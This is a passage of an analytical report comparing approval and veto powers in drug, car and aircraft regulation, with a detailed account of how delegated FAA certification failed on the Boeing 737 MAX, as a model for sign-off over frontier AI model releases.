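# Independent safety sign-off in aviation, nuclear power and medicine as a model for vetoes over AI launches

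## What sign-off authority is and how to compare one system with another

Sign-off authority is the legal or organisational power to approve a product for use, where the rules forbid its use without that approval. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all depend on it. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, a utility cannot load fuel into a reactor without a licence, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

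Researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed similar powers over frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployment. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complain in *An FDA for AI?* that such comparisons have mostly relied on vague metaphors. A more exact comparison has to start with what the older regulators can forbid and on what grounds. The grounds are difficult to set for AI because there is no agreement yet on what a model must show to pass, and it is an open question whether a veto can work without one.

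### Sale until someone objects, and sale only after approval

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market unless an approval is in effect, and the applicant must submit full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and effective. The maker of a dietary supplement can usually sell it without approval. According to the FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements*, the agency has no authority to approve supplements for safety or effectiveness before sale, and in many cases firms need not notify it.

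The two rules also put the burden of proof on different parties. A drug company has to persuade the FDA. When the government brings a case against a supplement as unsafe, the U.S. Code makes the government prove every element, before a court that considers the matter afresh. So when nobody knows whether a product does harm, the drug stays off the market and the supplement generally stays on it. (For a new supplement ingredient, too little safety information is itself a ground for action, but the government must prove that the information is lacking.)

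The FDA once had no power to demand evidence before a drug was sold. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, mainly for children with strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time FDA staff retrieved the remaining stock. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing AI models in the way aircraft are approved, describes this episode as the origin of the FDA's power to require evidence before sale.

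A dangerous product does not automatically need official approval before it is sold. Cars, for example, need it in the European Union but not in the United States. EU authorities check a vehicle type against safety standards before anyone may market it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles (European Transport Safety Council, *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes its standards as a minimum threshold of performance, and NHTSA (2020) restated the manufacturer's duty to certify that its vehicles meet them. The regulator has run compliance tests since 1968, but it does not issue approvals.

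Carpenter and Ezell use the term approval regulation for a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as putting the product on sale. They insist that the system include both the testing and the veto. A regulator can write detailed rules for drug trials because it needs the results for its decision, and companies follow the rules because they cannot sell the drug without approval. Since the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, the company also tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments rather than from the decision.

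### Advice, veto and approval

Having a "say" over a launch can mean different things. Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model on Thursday, and the chief executive, the head of product and a safety engineer meet on Tuesday. Early tests suggest that the model will help people break into computer networks, and the engineer wants three more weeks to find out how much.

If a safety officer has only the right to advise, the chief executive can listen to her objections and launch the model anyway without breaking any rule.

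Now suppose she has a veto, so she can stop a release even if everyone else in the room wants it. But the release goes ahead unless she objects. If she is ill on Tuesday, gets the results too late to read them, or doesn't want to be the one person who delays the launch, the model still goes out on Thursday.

If a safety reviewer has the power of approval, the launch can't go ahead until she signs, so it is delayed if she is ill. The product team has to bring her evidence that satisfies her, whereas with only a veto she would have to find a strong enough reason to object. Every approver also has a veto, because she can block a release by not signing, but someone with a veto isn't necessarily an approver.

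American drug law has used both a veto with a deadline and a requirement for approval. Under the 1938 statute that followed the Massengill deaths, a company could market a new drug if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness. Under the present statute, a drug cannot be marketed without an approval in effect.

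All of this assumes that the engineer's decision holds. An override is a superior's decision to approve, or to withhold approval, against the judgment of the assigned reviewers. If the chief executive can sign in the engineer's place, or reassign her and appoint someone who will sign, her sign-off is closer to formal advice than to a veto.

### Where the authority sits

A government regulator is the most familiar holder of sign-off authority. The FDA, for example, gets its authority from a statute, its reviewers do not work for the applicant, and the applicant cannot dismiss them. But that distance also means the regulator has to learn about the product largely from the company that wants to sell it.

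Alternatively, the regulator can delegate some of its approval powers to private persons or companies and supervise how they use them. The FAA relies on delegation so heavily that an engineer employed by a manufacturer may approve part of that manufacturer's aircraft. Such an engineer knows the product well and has the state's authority, but is paid by the company seeking approval.

The authority can also sit with an officer or a committee inside the company, under rules the company itself has adopted. In that case, it can be hard to tell whether a body advises or decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs before deployment. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The board's Safety and Security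 Committee can halt a model release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which suggests that a body with a veto may well prefer to make a request instead of using it.

### The stages of an AI release

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that safety engineers in fields such as aerospace and healthcare have traditionally focused on the decision to put a system into service, and less on later updates. An AI model comes into use gradually, and someone could hold a veto at any of five stages, although many models never go through all of them.

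The first is training, in which the developer produces the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. A developer can halt a training run or delete the result. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Theft is harder to undo because the weights are a computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that whoever obtains it is in much the same position as if they had trained the model, without paying for the training. The file exists before any launch meeting, which is why the proposal includes an approval before training as well as one before release.

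The next phase is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff or systems use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate phase between research and external deployment, with its own safeguards. The developer can withdraw access quickly. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it paused access to a model built for long tasks because limited internal use had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. But withdrawing access does not reverse what a model has already done, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it.

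A developer may then give access to selected partners, such as outside testers or a few large customers. It knows who they are and can end each partner's access separately. At public release anyone can sign up, but the developer can still restrict the model or take it down as long as it runs on computers the developer controls. By then people have acted on the model's answers and built products around it, so withdrawing it also hurts customers who did nothing wrong.

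Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, run it on their own machines and pass it on. The developer can remove the original from its website but cannot recall the copies, so a veto after publication cannot stop people from using the model. At each earlier stage, the developer can still prevent further use, provided that nobody has stolen the file.

### Acceptance criteria and safety cases

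An acceptance criterion is what a developer must show for a release to go ahead. The decision-maker sets it before judging the evidence. "Fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation" is a criterion, and McDermid and colleagues give targets of that order for traditional safety engineering. "The system must be safe" is too vague to be one, because two honest reviewers could study the same results and disagree about whether the system had passed.

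In a safety case, a developer lays out its reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The definition includes the setting because the dangers depend on it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it must limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory the most important protection may be a reliable way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

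The criterion sets out what the developer must prove, and the safety case is the attempt to prove it. Somebody still has to judge whether it succeeds. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator list its requirements for a model line by line and that the developer plan experiments to meet each one. Companies have not reached that point on their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

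### Six questions for every case

The same six questions apply to an aircraft certificate, a reactor licence and a company's launch committee, though the three appear to have little in common.

1. Who decides? It may be an agency, a committee or one named person, and it matters whether that person also works for the company that wants the release.

2. Where does the power come from? A statute binds the company until the legislature changes it. A delegated power lasts as long as the regulator leaves it in place, and a power that rests on company policy lasts until the company rewrites the policy.

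3. What is the acceptance criterion? It can be a number, a list of required tests or a phrase that leaves nearly everything to judgment. It also matters who wrote it, and whether they did so before the results came in.

4. Who produces the evidence? Usually the developer does, because the analysis requires a close view of the design. McDermid and colleagues report that independent scrutiny generally increases with the harm a system could do. In drug regulation, Carpenter and Ezell add, the regulator watches the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company.

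5. How can someone override the decision? A superior may approve over the reviewers' objections, or refuse when they want to approve. Some systems demand written reasons for this and others leave no trace of it.

6. What happens after release? Carpenter and Ezell distinguish the rules that apply before authorisation from the powers that remain afterwards. The FDA can require further trials, seek new warnings on the label or remove a drug from the market, so its approval is never quite final.

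## How the US aviation regulator approves an airliner and delegates the work

The FAA must approve an airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each individual aircraft. Engineers and inspectors employed by the manufacturer make many of these decisions on the agency's behalf, mostly by applying rules that existed before the project began.

### From application to passenger service

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA then settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. For an airliner, most of these rules come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes Part 25 as the standard for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds or with 20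 or more seats.

When no existing rule fits a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for that one design intended to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency increasingly relies on them for software, cybersecurity and the way pilots interact with automated controls. Special conditions can let a project continue despite a gap in the rules, but the FAA can write them only after someone notices the gap.

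Next, the company proposes how it will prove that the design meets each rule, and it usually tries to get the FAA's agreement before it spends money on tests. Then it produces the evidence. For example, to prove that pilots will notice a warning, it might record how pilots respond in a simulator. Aviation people call this the applicant's showing of compliance. An FAA specialist, or a delegate acting for the FAA, examines the evidence and decides whether it satisfies the rule. That decision is a finding of compliance, and a large project needs many of them.

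The FAA issues the type certificate once the findings are complete. It estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years. The certificate normally lasts indefinitely, although the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

A factory can build a good design badly, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. Before issuing one, the FAA reviews the manufacturer's facilities, manufacturing processes and quality checks. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate after final assembly. An inspector examines the aircraft and its records to confirm that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. An airline cannot put the aircraft into routine service without that certificate, even if identical aircraft are already flying.

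The FAA keeps some control after approving an airliner. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects, and the agency can respond with an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or replace a part on every aircraft of the type.

### New versions of old designs

Manufacturers often develop a new model from one that is already flying. The FAA can amend the existing type certificate unless the changes are so extensive that it would need to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. The FAA says an amendment typically takes three to five years.

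In general, the company must show that its changes meet the current rules, but in some circumstances the FAA can waive a newer requirement if the company demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. For system safety, the company must at least assess how the change affects the old analysis. According to the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the result can be as short as a statement that the existing assessment still applies.

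Amending an existing certificate saves a company from having to prove again that a wing that has flown millions of hours is sound. But a change to one part of the design can undermine an assumption that engineers made about another part decades earlier. The Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within months of each other, flew under an amended certificate.

### How rare a failure must be

Section 25.1309 of Part 25 governs failures in aircraft systems. It requires more serious failures to be rarer. Engineers classify failures by their effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and each class has its own limit on how often such failures may happen.

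| Class | Effect | How often it may happen | Guidance figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or slightly smaller safety margins | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft, but not on each one | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
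| Hazardous | Very large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never expected in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the legal text, which requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and defines that in words, as a failure that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the guidance, and a company may propose another way to comply.

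The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were working out how to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated, roughly, that failures in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such failures together. Checking the total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

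1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Two of the three numbers were therefore little better than educated guesses. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed under it, along with the other requirements, have proved acceptably safe in service. The agency does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate. No company could fly a new aircraft long enough to observe a failure that rare, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures could combine.

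An airliner's design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the company believes that failure to be. The FAA allows rare exceptions when it agrees that a failure is so implausible that it will not happen. If experience shows that a failure does occur, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable.

Software needs a different approach, because it can do the wrong thing without any part breaking. According to the guidance, testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible, so companies can instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for setting requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The more dangerous a malfunction would be, the more rigorous the process has to be.

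### The same part in four jobs

Suppose a company designs an electronic controller that fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. The FAA's requirements will depend on what the controller does.

If a system runs the seat-back screens, its failure has no safety effect. The company has to show that a fault in the screens can't disturb anything important, but a fairly simple review is enough.

The loss of some systems would be a major failure because the pilots would have much more to do. In such a system, the controller just meets the limit of one in 100,000 on its own. If similar equipment has a good record on other aircraft, the company can usually rely on that record and a review of the design.

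If the loss would be hazardous, the same controller would fail a hundred times more often than allowed. The company needs a far more reliable controller or a second one, and in most cases it must produce a detailed safety analysis with calculations.

A system whose loss would be catastrophic cannot rely on a single controller, so the company fits two, either of which can do the job alone. If they fail independently, and the crew learns at once when one has failed, the chance of losing both on a one-hour flight is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is well within the limit.

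But suppose the second controller is a standby that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it has already failed is about 1 in 100. The chance of losing both is then 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one in 10 million per hour, which is a hundred times too high. The company could test the standby every 10 hours to get back to one in a billion. The FAA would prefer the company to fit a monitor that detects the failure automatically.

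The company also has to look for anything that could disable both controllers at once, such as a shared power supply, overheating or the same mistake in both sets of software. If it misses one, multiplying the two controllers' failure probabilities will understate the chance of losing both.

The older rule was weak on hidden failures like the dead standby. When the FAA revised it in 2024, the agency acknowledged that its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which an undetected failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. For any such pair, a company must now show that adding more protection would be impractical. It must also keep the combined chance of the relevant hidden failures to no more than 1 in 1,000, and show that once a hidden failure is present, the remaining risk is no higher than the limit for a major failure.

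The FAA illustrates this with an invented system that could fail catastrophically in seven ways. Their combined probability is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the one-in-a-billion limit. The system still does not comply, because one hidden fault is too likely to be present, at 4 in 1,000, and two other combinations of faults leave too much risk once a hidden fault has occurred.

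For this revision, the FAA first proposed to apply the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could be burdensome where a catastrophe would also require several other failures, and aviation authorities in Brazil and Canada wanted the American rule to match the European one. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it in the rule only for the dangerous pairs of failures. Manufacturers therefore had a say in the standard, but in public and for all future designs, not while an engineer was deciding whether to approve a particular aircraft.

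All of these requirements depend on the class that the company's engineers judge a failure to belong to at the start. If they call a failure major when it is catastrophic, the design may pass with a single controller and a review of its service record. The class can also depend on what the pilots do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so a calculated probability of one in a billion may rest on an unquantified assumption that the crew respond correctly. The analysis can make that assumption if the warning is recognisable and the required action does not overload the crew.

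Even so, the rule makes a refusal much easier to defend. An engineer who withholds approval can cite a specific problem instead of arguing that the aircraft feels unsafe. If she says that the two controllers share a power supply, or that the company has put a failure in the wrong class, her critics have to answer that point.

### From individual delegates to company units

The FAA says delegation has been part of the American system since the 1920s. For much of that time it relied heavily on individual designees, private persons whom the agency authorised to do particular tasks. A Designated Engineering Representative (DER), for instance, could approve technical data in his own speciality. Some worked for manufacturers and others were consultants. *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says that a DER could do in weeks what might have taken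 the agency months, and might have spent years building trust with the same FAA staff.

Some companies held delegated powers too, under several older programmes. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) set dates for phasing these out and replaced them with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It widened the range of tasks the agency could delegate and made more companies eligible. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises the company, which sets up a unit of its own staff to make approvals. The agency then supervises the organisation and its procedures more than each individual's work.

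The FAA is still shifting delegated work from individuals to organisations. Under its current rulebook, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), it expects companies that obtain an ODA to sharply reduce their use of individual designees for the same work. The reason, quoted in the trade association NATA's article *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), is that managing organisations is "more efficient for the FAA" than managing many individuals.

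At the end of 2025, there were 63 ODA holders under the FAA's aircraft certification branch and nine under the branch that oversees airlines and pilots, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. The agency also still had 1,889 individual designees for aircraft certification. Most ODA holders cannot approve work on an entirely new design. Only 13 of the 53 entries in the FAA's *ODA Assignment List* (2025) include type certification, and most of those companies make engines, propellers, helicopters or smaller aircraft. Other holders, such as American Airlines, have authority over repairs and modifications.

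### Who appoints the signers and what the FAA keeps

The company chooses and pays the members of its ODA unit. If the company has authority over type certification, the FAA must now approve its choices, and a draft FAA order (2024) proposed adding this requirement to the agency's procedures. Senior managers must sign a memorandum accepting the company's responsibilities, and the FAA can end the authorisation at any time, according to *Organization Designation Authorization* by the law firm Adams and Reese.

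A unit member's approval has legal effect. Members may even issue airworthiness certificates. They must first inspect the aircraft and document the result, but for a standard certificate, the FAA receives the paperwork only after the member has issued the certificate.

The FAA itself sets the certification basis, writes any special conditions, approves the company's certification plans and issues the type certificate. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees each ODA, and federal law allows the agency to reconsider and reverse a delegate's decision.

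For each finding between the plan and the certificate, the FAA must choose whether to examine the item itself or leave it to the unit. The FAA says that it remains directly involved in testing and certifying new features and technologies. Under that policy, it would naturally delegate a conventional cabin fitting but not a new kind of flight control. The policy makes sense, but it works only if the agency recognises what is new.

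### The case for delegation, and the main objection

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. At the end of the 2025 financial year it had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft. Across all specialities, it hired 338 safety inspectors that year and lost 424. It also hired 60 safety engineers and planned to hire 90 in 2026, competing for them with the companies it regulates. If these staff had to make every routine finding, projects would take longer and specialists would have less time for the difficult findings.

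Another argument for delegation is that an engineer who has worked on a hydraulic system for ten years is more likely to spot a weakness in it than an official who sees it for the first time. The FAA argues that delegation multiplies the expertise available to it. The agency rejects the charge that companies certify themselves, because it sets the standards and supervises the people who apply them.

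The main objection is that a unit member's pay and promotion depend on an employer that has spent billions on the aircraft she may delay by refusing to make a finding. Her manager cannot legally sign in her place, but he doesn't need to if she learns that objecting will hurt her career. Rules adopted since the MAX accidents forbid interference, guarantee her access to FAA officials and require ethics training. These rules should help against open pressure, but they will do less about an engineer who has come to share her employer's confidence in the design and sincerely finds that it complies.

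The system depends on FAA staff who know enough to disagree with the company, and such people are hard to find. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists skill gaps in the agency's workforce as a continuing challenge. The FAA has to delegate because it lacks experts, and the same shortage makes it harder to check the delegates. If a company presents a new system as a small change to an old one, an overstretched agency may delegate the item it most needed to examine itself.

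## How delegated sign-off failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

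The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 under the ODA system, in which Boeing employees made many of the findings on the agency's behalf. The most detailed public account of how MCAS was approved is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

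### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they made the aircraft less stable close to a stall, where FAA rules require an airliner to handle smoothly. Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software called MCAS. It used a sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

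In the first design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline pilots would not normally meet, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one per flight. The sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. The House staff cite a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

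Boeing had earlier built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It drew on at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls. On the MAX, MCAS could activate repeatedly, and pilots who wanted to stop it for good had to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

### Who could have refused

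Early in the project, Boeing's engineers had to decide how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In November 2012 they simulated the failure with two test pilots. One, helped somewhat by teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked his colleagues whether to rate the failure hazardous, on the assumption that trained pilots would respond in time, or catastrophic, because some would not.

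Section 25.1309 does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing's internal documents rated the failure hazardous, provided that trained pilots recognised it and worked together. Six of these documents, written between 2015 and 2018, also recorded the ten-second result, and at least four members of Boeing's ODA unit prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. Any of the four could have taken the result to the FAA, but the House staff found no sign that anyone did. No rule required Boeing to share it.

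Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. When asked, a unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA's interests, agreed that this was acceptable. Boeing still named MCAS to regulators and sometimes called it new, but the chosen description gave the FAA less reason to look closely.

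In December 2015, a unit member who could contact the regulator directly asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. The concern was justified, but Boeing did not change the design.

Then Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Test pilots had found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so the engineers proposed to extend MCAS to those speeds and raise its maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change in March 2016. Either could have refused, but Teal later told the House staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

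A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because the system operated far outside normal flying. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS counteracting his attempts to adjust the stabiliser at low speed. The unit member who had asked about the single sensor pressed for a closer look. When another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else wrote that it wasn't a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time find the stabiliser badly out of position. At a meeting on 22 June, the group saw no need to redesign MCAS or do more flight tests.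 Boeing has since said that its experts and pilots expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

The FAA could still have refused approval itself. In April 2015 it had retained the authority to approve the stabiliser safety analysis, one of the main documents covering MCAS. Boeing submitted the analysis in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, of the flight-control computer, because some of the information was wrong, but at the same time it let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

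FAA staff only partly understood what they were delegating. In early briefings, Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would act only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to show that MCAS now worked at low speed. The Transportation Department's Inspector General also faulted Boeing for failing to submit documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

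Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the redesigned system's wider operating range, and FAA flight-test staff knew about it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). But the FAA's certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the Inspector General that they had not known, Courthouse News reported.

### Nobody had to break the rules

The central finding of the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) is that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Inspector General found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first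 crash. In an early 2019 draft that it never finalised, the FAA office that oversees Boeing had similarly found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no breach of the regulations.

The House committee's Democratic staff and its senior Republicans drew opposite conclusions from this. The staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The Republicans thought the Inspector General's 2020 timeline showed that the FAA had followed its process, and that the FAA and Boeing should re-examine the assumptions behind their decisions. Their statement appears in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*.

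The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gives the most thorough defence of the existing system. After the second crash, the Transportation Secretary appointed the committee, a panel of aviation and safety experts, to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. The committee judged the certification system effective, citing a fall in deaths on US airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

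The panel also found that the FAA at first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for itself and delegated 35 to Boeing, then delegated more as its confidence in the design grew. The Inspector General counted 79 of 91 plans as delegated by November 2016. The panel asked a wide range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of amending the old one, and all of them said no. The panel did want the FAA to look more closely at how a changed part affects the unchanged ones, and at the combined effect of many changes over the years.

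That safety record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation alone makes airliners dangerous. But the record also reflects training, maintenance and air traffic control, so it cannot show how much delegation contributed. The panel described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault, so its findings are a better guide to how the system normally works than to what went wrong on the MAX.

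### Conflict of interest

Boeing's employees may not have been free to judge its aircraft. In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, the company surveyed its unit members, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

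The problem extends beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by Democratic staff, draws on interviews with seven named whistleblowers from the FAA and industry. One of them, Richard Kucera, had worked on a large jet engine at GE, where he had to prepare engines to pass conformity tests and also test, on the FAA's behalf, whether those same engines conformed to their design. Assessors paid by AI companies to examine their models could face the same conflict of interest.

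Still, the survey measured pressure in general, not pressure over MCAS. The unit member who came closest to finding the flaw spoke up more than once, and his colleagues gave him answers that turned out to be wrong. There is no evidence that fear stopped him from going further. The conflict of interest does help explain why bad news stayed inside the company. The unit members who saw the ten-second result, or agreed to play down the novelty of MCAS, acted more like Boeing engineers than FAA representatives.

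Moving the decision into the agency would not have removed the pressure either. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason employees didn't report them. The House staff also describe how FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

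### Fragmented review

MCAS fell under two separate certification plans. One group saw the flight tests, another judged the safety analyses, and a third decided on pilot training. During the certification of the MAX, the FAA and Boeing worked through 88 issue papers, which set out questions that need particular attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

The international panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. Nobody can prove this, but the panel's members certify aircraft for a living.

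A staff shortage made it harder for the FAA to piece together the information it had. According to the Senate staff, the agency had about 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee some 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf, or roughly one for every 60. Delegation adds to the fragmentation because information must also pass from the manufacturer to the regulator. In this case, information about the redesign did reach the FAA, but it wasn't shared between the agency's offices.

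### A change made after review

Boeing approved the enlarged version of MCAS almost a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, and more than eight months before the agency accepted the stabiliser analysis, so there was time for a proper review. These dates do not quite support the claim that Boeing enlarged MCAS after the FAA had finished looking at it.

But the change came after the FAA had come to see MCAS as unimportant, and nothing forced anyone to reconsider. In Boeing's own documents, the passage on pilot reactions also stayed virtually the same from 2015 to 2018, even though the movement it was supposed to cover grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

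The larger movement clearly mattered. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two MCAS activations if the pilot did not correct them. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. But MCAS depended on one sensor from the beginning, so the late change cannot be the whole explanation.

### A wrong assumption about pilots

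Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and would deal with it within four seconds. This matched the FAA's guidance. The international panel looked for studies to support the reaction times in that guidance and found none. It also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

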